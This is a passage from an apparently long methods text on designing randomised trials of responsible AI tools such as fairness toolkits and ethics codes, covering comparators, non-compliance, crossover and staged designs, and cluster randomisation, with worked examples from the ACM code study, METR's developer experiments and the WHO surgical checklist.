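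The bank could reduce this risk by telling the waiting teams to carry on with their normal checks, and by recording whether they do. It also has to measure everything it needs before the wait ends, because there is no control group afterwards. A waiting list therefore suits a question about the next model better than one about habits three years from now.

### Equal time and rival toolkits

Besides the software, the toolkit teams get two hours away from their deadlines, an expert's attention, and the message that management cares about fairness. A neutral session of the same length gives the control teams the time and attention but not the message, while a reminder about fairness gives them the message but not the time. To find out which of these matters, researchers need to decide which one to hold constant.

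Neutral activities are hard to design. A session on data quality might narrow the gap by itself, if women's records have more missing entries than men's. A dull session might drive people away. In a depression trial that the NIH panel describes, 87% of patients receiving cognitive behavioural therapy completed at least 12 of the 16 sessions, but only 73% of those in the comparison programme did. That programme taught patients about their illness, in sessions that were half an hour shorter. The panel considers artificial comparators a poor basis for decisions about adoption, because nobody would choose them in practice. A bank deciding whether to adopt a fairness toolkit, for example, would not be considering a lesson on documenting code as the alternative.

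A rival toolkit is a realistic alternative, but the difference between two decent toolkits will usually be small, so the trial has to be large. If one toolkit normally comes with a two-hour session and the other with a one-hour session, the bank should keep those lengths, because making them equal would test a version of one toolkit that nobody sells. A non-significant result would not show that the toolkits are equally good, so a bank that hopes to switch to a cheaper toolkit should set the largest acceptable loss in advance, as it would for accuracy.

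Comparing two rival interventions is riskier in this field than in medicine, where the established treatment has usually already beaten something weaker. Fairness toolkits have hardly any such record, so if two produce similar results, both may be useless. A third arm with usual practice would show whether they are. The panel is wary of three-arm trials, which cost more and can produce confusing patterns of results, but here the extra arm would often be worth the cost.

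### A code of ethics against a sentence about ethics

A reminder requires almost no resources but can still have an effect, as it did in the four-arm experiment by Cowgill and colleagues. If a control group receives even a hint that ethics matters, the trial no longer compares the tool with no intervention. A well-known experiment on a code of ethics illustrates this problem.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) publishes a code of ethics meant as a basis for ethical decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether seeing the code changes what developers say they would do. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

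Participants read that they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 34 students and 56 professionals to a control group and told them that strong ethical standards were the backbone of the company's culture. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that the backbone was the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text.

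Everyone then considered 11 hypothetical cases in random order. The researchers adapted most of them from questions programmers had posted online, and the rest from an earlier study of business codes of ethics. The cases covered matters such as collecting users' data, being honest with customers and writing software that cheats an emissions test. For each case, participants could choose one of two actions or say they were unsure. In one case, the two actions were downloading data to a personal hard drive to keep working at home and staying late at the office.

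McNamara and colleagues compared the two groups' answers to each case, separately for students and professionals, and corrected for the number of tests. They found no statistically significant difference in any case. A recalculation from their published counts supports this. Without the correction, only one of the 22 comparisons has a p-value below 0.05, which is about what chance alone would produce. (In a case about intellectual property, 35 of 49 professionals with the code chose the first action, against 28 of 56 in the control group, p ≈ 0.02.)

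The title of NC State's press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn’t Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is a stronger conclusion than these data support. With groups of 49 and 56 professionals, and half of the control group choosing a given action, a single test has 80% power only to detect a change of at least about 27 percentage points. For the students, the change would have to be about 35 points. In the case about a developer's responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals with the code and 59% of those without it chose the first action. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from about −6 to 31 points, so the code may have had no effect or a large one. McNamara and colleagues acknowledge that a larger sample might have produced significant results.

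The control condition also limits what the experiment can show. If telling developers about a company's ethical standards made them more careful, and showing them the code had the same effect, both groups would improve equally and the experiment would find no difference. It therefore tested whether the code adds anything to a general statement about ethics. That is useful to a company that already tells its staff that ethics matters, as most do. The experiment does not show how developers would have answered if nobody had mentioned ethics.

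Other features of the experiment could have hidden an effect. Thirty-nine of the professionals already knew that the ACM had a code, though they may not have read it. Some cases left little room for improvement. In one, 32 of the 34 students in the control group chose to stay late rather than take the data home. Participants spent only a few minutes with the code and only said what they would do, so the experiment provides little evidence about months of training or about behaviour at work. The results do make it unlikely that a brief look at the code causes very large changes in what developers say they would do.

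McNamara and colleagues also noticed that none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen emissions scandal in one of the cases said they would write the cheating software. Students who did not mention the scandal were more likely to say they would (p = 0.013). The researchers suggest that news stories might influence developers more than codes of ethics do. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may already have been more cautious. A trial could test the suggestion by randomly assigning developers to read about the scandal.

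### What teams already do

Usual practice is the natural comparator for a bank deciding whether to introduce a toolkit, but it is also the one researchers control least. The bank may already have a group that reviews models, lawyers who ask about discrimination and developers who use free fairness software. A coding assistant may also suggest comparing error rates by sex without being asked. Removing the assistants would make the comparison less realistic and might not be possible, since some developers have refused to join an experiment that could make them work without AI.

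Two trials can therefore both report a comparison with usual practice even though their control groups have almost nothing in common. Kraiss and colleagues describe an earlier study of 141 smoking trials, in which differences in the support that control groups received accounted for differences of up to 15 percentage points in their quitting rates, from 8% to 23%. Most published reports would not have revealed these differences in support. The study's researchers asked the trials' authors for unpublished material and found 70% more techniques for changing behaviour than the published material mentioned. The published material also described comparators less well than experimental programmes.

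A vague label can also mislead decision-makers. *Usual and Unusual Care* describes how British researchers tested an intensive form of care for people with severe mental illness against the existing community teams, which they labelled "treatment as usual". Good early results led to large public investment, but later trials found that the new service was no better at keeping people out of hospital. One reviewer argued that researchers could have discovered this years earlier if they had treated the community teams as a serious alternative and described them as carefully as the new service.

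The bank should also distinguish what its policy requires from what its teams do. Suppose its rules already require teams to check error rates by sex, but only half do. If the control teams carry on as they are, the trial tests whether the toolkit improves on current practice. The bank could instead make the control teams follow the rules, to test whether the toolkit works better than enforcement, which might be cheaper than new software.

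For each team in both arms, researchers could record which fairness checks it ran, what changes reviewers requested, how many hours the work took, which version of a coding assistant it used, and what the assistant suggested. The version matters because a supplier can update an assistant during the trial. Automatic logs are better than a monthly questionnaire, because asking control teams every month whether they have checked for bias reminds them to do so. *Control intervention design for preclinical and clinical trials*, by stroke researchers, recommends that a trial's protocol describe the planned comparator and how the researchers will monitor it, and that the final report describe what the control group actually received.

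Recording only what the control teams do would miss changes that the trial causes in how other people treat them. *Usual and Unusual Care* gives the example of a trial of therapy for depression, in which doctors who know that a patient is in the control group become more likely to prescribe antidepressants. Similarly, a bank's reviewers might inspect a team's models more strictly if they know the team doesn't have the toolkit. This would shrink the toolkit's measured effect, even if the toolkit worked well.

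### Withholding a tool that duplicates a legal duty

The usual ethical justification for withholding a tool that could prevent discrimination is equipoise. Under this principle, researchers should run a trial only when they are genuinely uncertain which arm will do better, so that nobody knowingly gives the control group something worse. That uncertainty is real for most responsible AI tools. But the justification is weaker here than in medicine, where the patients who bear the risk have usually agreed to take part. In the bank's trial, loan applicants bear the risk without being asked.

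The bank can reduce the problem by withholding the toolkit but still requiring the check that it performs. Control teams would still have to meet every legal duty, using their own methods. In the European Union, the AI Act will soon also require providers of high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness, to examine their data for possible bias and take steps to prevent it, but it does not require any particular toolkit.

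The EU amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's third annex, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, last updated in October 2026. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, confirms that these uses include access to essential services, the category that covers credit scoring. As of December 2026, the Act therefore does not yet oblige a bank to check a lending model for bias.

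Other duties already apply, and Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* stresses that the amendments did not suspend them. EU law prohibits discrimination by sex or ethnic origin in services such as lending, whatever software a team uses. The AI Act also requires companies to promote their staff's knowledge of AI, although Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* explains that they no longer have to ensure a specific level. A bank could withhold the toolkit's two-hour session from the control teams, but it should not cancel their ordinary AI training.

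A trial that starts in 2027 could run past the December deadline. Control teams would probably begin new bias checks before the deadline, so the toolkit's measured effect might shrink even if the toolkit stayed the same. After the deadline, the trial would compare the toolkit with other ways of complying. Those may vary a lot, because by October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply, the one on quality management.

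Researchers have more freedom if the models never reach a customer. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market or into service, but it does apply to testing in real-world conditions. The bank could therefore give every team an extra assignment on old loan records, even after December 2027, though data protection law would still apply.

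In either kind of trial, control teams should have the same access to data as the toolkit teams. A team can't use a toolkit to compare error rates between ethnic groups unless it knows each applicant's ethnicity, and EU law restricts the use of such data. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amended Act contains a new legal basis for using sensitive data to detect bias. If the bank relied on it only for the toolkit teams, the trial would measure the combined effect of the toolkit and the data.

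Researchers also need to decide what to do if they discover that a control team's model discriminates. *Usual and Unusual Care* describes a similar problem in ENRICHD, a heart disease trial. The trial's researchers tested patients in both arms for depression before treatment began, and told a patient's doctor if they diagnosed major depression. A trial of management consulting also gave the factories in its control group a diagnosis. In both arms of the bank's trial, the researchers could record each model's gap and then report any serious problem to the bank before release. This would not affect the primary outcome, because they would already have measured it.

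### Teams that don't use what they get

Some teams in the toolkit arm will never open the toolkit, and some control teams will find a free one. An intention-to-treat analysis still compares all the teams according to the arm the researchers assigned them to. The *Clinician's Guide to Evaluating and Developing eHealth Interventions for Mental Health* lists this kind of analysis among the marks of a rigorous trial. The guide also warns against dropping participants whose results are missing, and recommends statistical methods that account for the missing data.

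Suppose the average gap is five points in the toolkit arm and seven points in the control arm, which continues its usual practice. Offering the toolkit has narrowed the gap by two points. The bank's managers need to know this effect because some teams would also ignore the toolkit if the bank introduced it everywhere. A team that intends to use the toolkit needs to know instead how much using it helps.

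If 60% of teams in the toolkit arm use a toolkit and 20% of control teams do, the assignment changed what 40% of teams did. If those teams produced the whole two-point improvement, then

effect of use = difference in average gap / difference in use = 2 / (0.6 − 0.2) = 5 points

The five points are the average effect on compliers, the teams that use the toolkit only because the researchers assigned it to them. The table shows one set of invented figures that would produce these results, with 100 teams in each arm.

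| Kind of team | Teams in each arm | Average gap in the control arm | Average gap in the toolkit arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a toolkit in either arm | 20 | 1 point | 1 point |
| Uses a toolkit only if assigned to it (complier) | 40 | 6 points | 1 point |
| Uses no toolkit in either arm | 40 | 11 points | 11 points |
| **All teams** | **100** | **7 points** | **5 points** |

Dropping the teams that did not follow their assignment, and comparing the 60 users in the toolkit arm with the 80 non-users in the control arm, overstates the toolkit's effect. The average gap is 1 point for these users and 8.5 points for these non-users, so the toolkit appears to narrow the gap by 7.5 points, 1.5 times the true effect on compliers. Comparing users with non-users within the toolkit arm overstates the effect even more, giving 10 points.

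Both comparisons undo the randomisation. Random assignment made the two arms alike, with 40 careless teams in each, but the teams decided whether to use a toolkit. Dropping the non-users removes the careless teams from the toolkit arm and leaves their counterparts in the control arm. This introduces the same kind of selection bias as surveying volunteers. McNamara and colleagues did something similar on a small scale when they repeated their tests without the students who had neither opened the full code nor spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company. They excluded only two people from the group with the code, so this probably made no difference.

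Dividing by the difference in use avoids this error because it starts from the randomised comparison, but it requires further assumptions. The most doubtful is that assignment affects the gap only through use of the toolkit. If the training session alone narrowed the gap by half a point in every team the bank invited, including those that never opened the software, only 1.5 of the two points would come from use. The effect on compliers would then be 1.5 / 0.4 = 3.75 points, not 5.

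The calculation also assumes that no team does the opposite of what the researchers assign, for example by using a toolkit only when it is in the control arm. One team's assignment must not affect another team's model. "Use" must mean the same thing in both arms, which is questionable if toolkit teams run a full audit on every model while control teams try some free software once. Researchers should define use before the trial and measure it with the same logs in both arms.

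The larger estimate is also less precise. With 115 teams in each arm and a standard deviation of 5.4 points, the 95% confidence interval for the two-point effect runs from about 0.6 to 3.4 points. Dividing both ends by 0.4 gives an interval from about 1.5 to 8.5 points for the effect on compliers. If the arms had differed by only 10 percentage points in use, this second interval would be four times as wide and of very little use to the bank.

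Neither estimate predicts the effect of making the toolkit compulsory at the bank, because that would depend on the 40 teams in each arm that use no toolkit regardless of what the researchers assign. These teams have the largest gaps and so the most to gain, but they might run the software once, file the results and change nothing.

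## Using the same developers or teams as their own comparison

In the bank's trial, comparing the toolkit with usual practice required about 115 teams in each arm, mostly because teams differ so much. Few banks have 230 lending teams. Researchers can use fewer if they compare each developer's or team's results with the tool to its own results without it. Anything that stays the same about a team, such as its skill or its manager's interest in fairness, then cancels out. But nobody can do the same work with and without a tool at once, so the two results come from different dates or tasks.

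| Design | How it works | What it removes | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after | Every team works without the tool, then with it | Lasting differences between teams | Anything else that changed in the meantime |
| Crossover | Each developer works with and without the tool, in an order set by lot | Also the average effect of practice | Carry-over from the first session to the second |
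| Random assignment of each task | A lot decides, task by task, whether the developer may use the tool | Also systematic differences between tasks | Effects of one task on the next, and developers' choice of which tasks to submit |
| Staged rollout | Every team gets the tool, on a date set by lot | Lasting differences, and changes over time that affect all teams alike | A longer trial, and assumptions about how the effect develops |

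### Before and after

In the simplest design, researchers measure every team, introduce the tool and measure again. What they see is

observed change = effect of the tool + change that would have happened anyway

and two measurements can't separate the two terms. In six months the bank's lending teams might get a better coding assistant, hire a statistician or hear that a regulator is asking about discrimination. Any of these could narrow the gap between men and women without help from the toolkit.

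The comparison is especially misleading if the bank starts with the teams that have just had a bad result. Suppose that measured gaps average seven points, and that half of the variation between them is temporary, because of small test samples and random seeds. The bank gives the toolkit to teams with a measured gap of 15 points. Their next models would have an average gap of

7 + 0.5 × (15 − 7) = 11 points

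even if nobody opened the toolkit. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A before-and-after study would credit the toolkit with an improvement of four points.

The design is more convincing when an outcome has been stable for a long time and then changes sharply after the intervention. If no team had written a datasheet in three years and most wrote one in the month after receiving the template, few people would doubt that the template caused the change.

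### Crossover and the order effect

Practice is a problem even within a single week, as in the study by Dong and colleagues, where all participants did the control session first. A crossover trial deals with this by having a random half of the participants use the tool first.

Suppose a developer carries out four fairness checks in a first session without the tool, two more if it is their second session, and one more if they use the tool.

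| Order | First session | Second session | With the tool minus without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control first | 4 | 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 | 3 |
| Tool first | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 | −1 |

If everyone starts without the tool, the study reports an effect of 3, although the true effect is 1. If everyone started with the tool, the reported effect would be −1, and the tool would look harmful. Averaging the two estimates gives the true effect, (3 − 1) / 2 = 1, and half the difference between them gives the order effect, (3 + 1) / 2 = 2.

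The two orders need equal weight. If eight people started without the tool and four started with it, an unweighted average of all 12 differences would be 1.7. The sessions also need different tasks so that people don't repeat their own work, and researchers should therefore vary both which task is done with the tool and which task comes first.

A crossover can save a lot of recruiting. If ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between people and not between one person's sessions, then

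people needed with separate groups / people needed in a crossover = 2 / (1 − ρ)

If the correlation between a person's two measurements (ρ) is 0.5, a crossover trial needs a quarter as many people as a parallel-group trial. This is attractive in a field where experiments have had 12 or 23 participants, but the formula assumes that the first session affects the second only through practice.

### What a developer can't unlearn

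In a drug trial, researchers can wait between the two periods until the first drug has left the body, but a month's wait won't make a developer forget how to compare error rates for men and women.

Suppose that the tool's whole benefit carries over. People who start with the tool now score 5 with it and 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 without it, a difference of −2. Those who start without it still show a difference of 3. The average is 0.5, half the true effect. In general,

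crossover estimate = true effect − carry-over / 2

so the better a tool teaches people, the more a crossover underestimates it. There is some evidence that this would happen with responsible AI tools. In the *Farsight* experiment, people who had used the software went on to list two or three more harms by themselves than they had before.

Researchers can look for carry-over by adding up each person's two scores. In the example, the scores add up to 4 + 7 = 11 for people who start without the tool and 5 + 7 = 12 for people who start with it, and the difference of one is the carry-over. But this test compares different people, so it lacks the precision that researchers chose a crossover to get. If a small study finds no carry-over, that is only weak evidence that there was none.

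Carry-over doesn't affect the first session, where people with the tool score 5 and people without it score 4, giving the correct difference of 1. But using only that session turns the crossover into an ordinary trial with separate groups, so researchers who expect carry-over should plan from the start for the number of people such a trial needs. A crossover suits tools whose effect stops when people stop using them, such as two layouts for the same chart of error rates. It doesn't suit ethics training, which is meant to change what people do afterwards.

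### A coin flip for every task

Each developer does many tasks, so researchers can also randomise individual tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI systems can do, has used this design twice to study AI coding assistants. Both experiments tested productivity, not governance, so they don't show whether a checklist or toolkit makes AI systems fairer. But they studied professionals doing their own work, which trials of responsible AI tools have rarely done, and the second experiment shows how the design can fail.

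For the first, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and were paid $150 an hour. The effect was

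*S* = average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed − 1

Listing the tasks before the coin flip was an important safeguard. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can increase both without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code. A trial of a dataset template needs the same precaution, because if researchers count completed datasheets, a team can raise its score by splitting one dataset into three.

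Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The result applies to early-2025 tools and developers who knew their code extremely well, so it is no guide to how AI affects developers now. The gap between the developers' beliefs and their measured times is more likely to last, and it is a good reason not to base a trial of a fairness tool on whether developers say it helped.

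Despite randomisation, the 136 tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder than the 110 without, judging by the developers' forecasts. The raw averages differed by 34%, but Becker and colleagues arrived at 19% after adjusting for the forecasts. The adjustment was fair because the developers had made their forecasts before the coin flip.

Developers mostly kept to their assignments. In 54 screen recordings of tasks without AI, the researchers found three cases of cheating. A bigger concern is that developers knew which tasks allowed AI when they decided what to work on first, and that they reported their own hours. The researchers found similar results with other measures of time.

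### How the second experiment went wrong

METR (2026) reports a new experiment, begun in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 code repositories. The estimates now suggested that AI saved time. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (95% confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because by then many developers did not want to work without AI.

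Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 2 hours each without AI and 1.8 with it, and two that take 20 hours each without AI and 2 with it. Over all ten tasks, AI cuts the total time from 56 hours to 18.4, or by 67%. If the developer submits only the eight small tasks, even a perfectly run trial would measure a cut of only 10%.

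Random assignment can't correct for the tasks developers withhold, because it makes the two conditions comparable only for the tasks that enter the study. A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), estimated a time saving of 6% across the whole sample but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Tasks that nobody submitted could have had even larger savings. The same problem occurred in a milder form in the first experiment. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI.

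Some developers in METR's study were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If people abandon the longest tasks in the control condition, the average time for the remaining tasks is too short, and AI looks less useful than it is. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with slow work. Developers who left an AI agent running while they did something else found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

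With a fairness checklist, developers would probably be reluctant to be assigned the checklist rather than the control condition. They might hold back urgent models to avoid it, leaving only less urgent work in the trial. The bank could prevent this by randomising every model on its release schedule, including those the teams would prefer to leave out, and by following up the ones they never finish.

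### METR's redesigns

METR proposed six approaches. People might be more willing to accept their assignment if experiments were shorter and more intense, possibly with higher pay. Giving everyone the same task would stop them from choosing what to submit. Randomising developers instead of tasks would also help reduce this selection, but METR expects more people to refuse because the control group would have to work without AI throughout. The comparison would also be less precise. The other three proposals were to study existing data on how developers use AI, to improve questionnaires, and to test AI agents working alone. These don't require anyone to give up AI, but they aren't randomised comparisons of people working with and without it.

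METR has since tried several of them. According to its list of research notes (*Notas de investigación*), one of its researchers used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff's sessions with a coding agent to estimate an upper limit on the time saved. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the *value* of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. The gap may arise because people use AI for tasks that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 result. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may not be representative.

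METR also studied Anthropic from the inside for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Researchers who test a responsible AI tool inside a company should therefore agree with the company before they start that they may publish the primary outcome, whatever it turns out to be.

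The most direct successor is a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned people to use one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6, on the same task. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

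Nobody had to work without AI, so participants had much less reason to refuse. But the pilot measures only the advantage of a newer model over an older one on a single task, and can't show how much either helps compared with no AI. A company whose developers would not give up their fairness toolkit could similarly randomise them to the old or new version. As with rival toolkits, the trial would have to be large, and it would again compare different people.

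### When one task changes the next

Even if developers submitted every task and finished them all, randomising tasks would assume that using a tool on Monday's task does not affect Tuesday's. That assumption is doubtful for any intervention that changes how people think. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, discuss an experiment in Wisconsin in which a judge saw a computed risk score for even-numbered cases only. They argue that people like to be consistent, so a judge who sees the score in only some cases may ignore it even when it is shown. The experiment would then underestimate the score's effect in a court that shows it for every case. Similarly, a lending team given a checklist for half of its models might ignore it or apply it to all of them, and either response would shrink the difference between the two halves.

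Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define the effects involved separately. They write about people such as doctors who receive an algorithm's recommendation, but their definitions also work for a developer who gets an automatic alert about biased data. The figures below are invented.

| The developer's history | Alert on the current models? | Models audited, out of ten |
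|---|---|---|
| Has never had the alert | No | 2 |
| Has never had the alert | Yes, for the first time | 6 |
| Has had it for months | Yes | 5 |
| Has had it for months | No, someone has just switched it off | 4 |

The immediate effect is 6 − 2 = 4 models. The habituation effect, 5 − 6 = −1, is the change caused by repeated use, which is negative here because the developer has begun to ignore some alerts. The immediate and habituation effects add up to the global effect of having the alert all the time instead of never, 5 − 2 = 3. The skilling effect, 4 − 2 = 2, is the effect that remains after the alert is removed.

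Now suppose researchers switch the alert on and off at random for each model, and seeing it half the time changes developers as much as seeing it all the time. After a few months, the researchers are comparing 5 audits with 4, so they report an effect of 1 instead of 3. The two audits they miss come from a lasting change in habits, which is the effect a company would most want. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour over time.

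### Staged rollout

A staged rollout avoids the problem of unlearning because no team gives up the toolkit. All teams start without it, and each gets it at a randomly assigned time. The table shows invented averages for three groups of teams, with bold figures for the quarters in which a group has the toolkit.

| Models audited, out of ten | January–March | April–June | July–September | October–December |
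|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, starts in April | 3 | **6** | **7** | **8** |
| Group 2, starts in July | 2 | 3 | **6** | **7** |
| Group 3, starts in October | 4 | 5 | 6 | **9** |

The toolkit adds two audits, and every group would have improved by one audit per quarter without it. A before-and-after comparison gives 4 for each group, twice the true effect. Subtracting the average of the other figures from the average of the bold ones gives 3.3, which is also too high because the quarters with the toolkit are mostly late ones.

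The correct analysis compares changes over the same months. Between the first and second quarters, group 1 gains three audits while the two waiting groups gain one, so the effect is 2. Between the second and third, group 2 gains three and group 3, still waiting, gains one, which again gives 2. Researchers usually combine such comparisons in a regression:

audits = team's usual level + level for that quarter + τ × (1 if the team has the toolkit, 0 if not) + error

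The term for the quarter adjusts for anything that affects all the teams equally, such as a new coding assistant or a legal deadline, but not for an event that affects only one group. Choosing the order by lot matters too, because if the keenest teams went first, they might have improved faster than the others anyway.

By the fourth quarter every group has the toolkit, so the regression compares group 3, which has just started, with groups that started earlier. That works only if the toolkit's effect stays the same over time. Suppose it adds two audits in a team's first quarter and four in each later quarter, as people get used to it. Between the third and fourth quarters, group 2 would gain three audits, one from the general trend and two from experience. Group 3 would also gain three, one from the trend and two from starting to use the toolkit, so comparing the groups would suggest that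 the toolkit does nothing. Researchers can avoid this by using only groups still waiting for the toolkit as the comparison, or by estimating a separate effect for each quarter since a team started.

Wang and Baiocchi propose an extension called the stepped double wedge, in which some people start using the tool at staggered dates, others stop at staggered dates, some have it throughout and some never do. This design can estimate all four of their effects, including what people retain after losing the tool. With 12 monthly periods there are 24 different schedules, so the trial needs at least 24 people to put one on each, and many more for precise estimates. A company that only wants to know the global effect would do better to give half of its developers the tool and the other half nothing.

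### One surgical checklist, several comparisons

Researchers have tested the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist with several of these designs. The checklist has an operating team stop and confirm points such as the patient's identity before they go on. Haynes and colleagues (2009) introduced it in eight hospitals around the world and compared patients treated before and after. Deaths fell by nearly half and complications by more than a third. Urbach and colleagues (2014) made the same kind of comparison in 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, and found no significant reduction in either.

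Both studies are before-and-after comparisons, so the design alone can't explain why their results differ. The Canadian study covered more than 200,000 operations, so it is unlikely to have missed a benefit as large as the first study's by chance. The hospitals may have used the checklist differently. Those in the first study had joined a research project and had help introducing the checklist, whereas Ontario's had to report publicly how often they used it, which rewards ticking the boxes even if nobody stops to talk. The hospitals in the first study may also have improved for other reasons while researchers were watching, and a before-and-after comparison would include that improvement in the checklist's apparent effect.

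Smaller studies add little. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including a British study of 965 orthopaedic operations by Sewell and colleagues (2011). Deaths fell from 1.9% to 1.6% and complications from 8.5% to 7.6%, but neither change was significant. Detecting even a halving of the initial 1.9% death rate would take about 2,400 operations in each period, by the formula for comparing two proportions. The researchers also took the "before" figures from past records but followed the later patients as they were treated. If that led them to notice more complications in the second period, it would have hidden some of the benefit.

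The same review shows how easily a single result can stand out. In an American study by Tillman and colleagues (2013), surgical wound infections hardly changed overall, from 3.13% to 2.96%. In colorectal surgery they fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, the only significant change among seven specialties. In heart surgery they rose from 7.4% to 13.9%, though that could be chance.

A longer record helps to rule out an existing trend as the cause of an improvement. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* describes a study by Ramsay and colleagues (2019) of more than five million hospital admissions in Scotland. Before the checklist, the death rate after surgery was falling by 0.003 percentage points a year. While hospitals were introducing it, the rate fell by 0.069 points a year, far more than the earlier trend could explain, and patients who did not have surgery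 showed no similar improvement. But the checklist was part of a national safety programme, and the study can't separate the checklist's effect from that of the rest of the programme.

In a staged rollout by Haugen and colleagues (2015), five surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals started using the checklist one after another, in random order. Complications fell by about two-fifths, but deaths did not fall significantly overall. A general improvement in the hospitals' care is a less likely explanation than in the first study, because at each step some specialties were still waiting for the checklist. However, there were only five groups, so if one specialty hired a better surgeon in the month it received the checklist, having thousands of patients in the trial would do little to correct the error.

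## Randomising whole teams

Researchers can't assign some responsible AI tools to individual developers, because a team writes one datasheet for its dataset and releases one model. If four of a team's eight developers received a release checklist, the other four would sit in the same meetings and edit the same code. *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2022) describes other measures that apply to a whole team, such as adding an ethicist to it or building responsible AI principles into its development process.

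For tools like these, researchers can use cluster randomisation, which randomly assigns whole teams to the arms of the trial. In *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, Hemming and Taljaard (2023) call this method necessary when an intervention works at the group level. Otherwise they prefer to randomise individuals, because cluster trials need more people and are more prone to bias.

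No published trial seems to have randomised whole AI teams to a responsible AI tool, though companies may have run some privately. The experiments by Boyd, by Cowgill and colleagues and by Dong and colleagues all assigned individuals. Several workplace trials of AI assistants also assigned individuals, including the Google trial in *How much does AI impact development speed* (2024) and the coding assistant trial in *Dear Diary* (Butler, Suh and colleagues, 2024). Assigning individuals suits a tool that one person can use alone.

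These trials do show that companies will accept a lottery. In *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), 56 firms that could buy only a few licences for Microsoft's office assistant assigned some of them at random among more than 6,000 workers, and kept to the assignment for at least six months. Most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the lottery, because everyone in it had only a 50% chance of a licence. On average, 38% of the workers with a licence used the assistant in a given week.

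### The design effect

Developers on the same team share a manager, a code base and habits, so their results tend to be alike. The intracluster correlation, ρ, is the share of the variation in an outcome that lies between teams. If the outcome has variance σ² across all developers, the average of a team of *m* people has variance

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / *m*] = (σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Adding people to a team shrinks only the within-team part of the variation. The factor in the second pair of square brackets is the design effect. Researchers must multiply the sample size of an individually randomised trial by this number when they randomise whole teams.

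If the outcome is each developer's score on a test of responsible practice, an individually randomised trial needs 64 people per arm to detect a difference of half a standard deviation with 80% power. *The effectiveness of a Supported Self-management task-shifting intervention for adult depression* uses the same figure as its starting point. With teams of eight and an intracluster correlation of ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.2 = 2.4, so a trial that randomises whole teams needs 64 × 2.4 ≈ 154 people per arm, or 20 teams per arm.

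| Team size | Design effect if ρ = 0.2 | People per arm | Teams per arm | Teams per arm if ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 103 | 26 | 19 |
| 8 | 2.4 | 154 | 20 | 11 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 256 | 16 | 7 |
| 32 | 7.2 | 461 | 15 | 6 |

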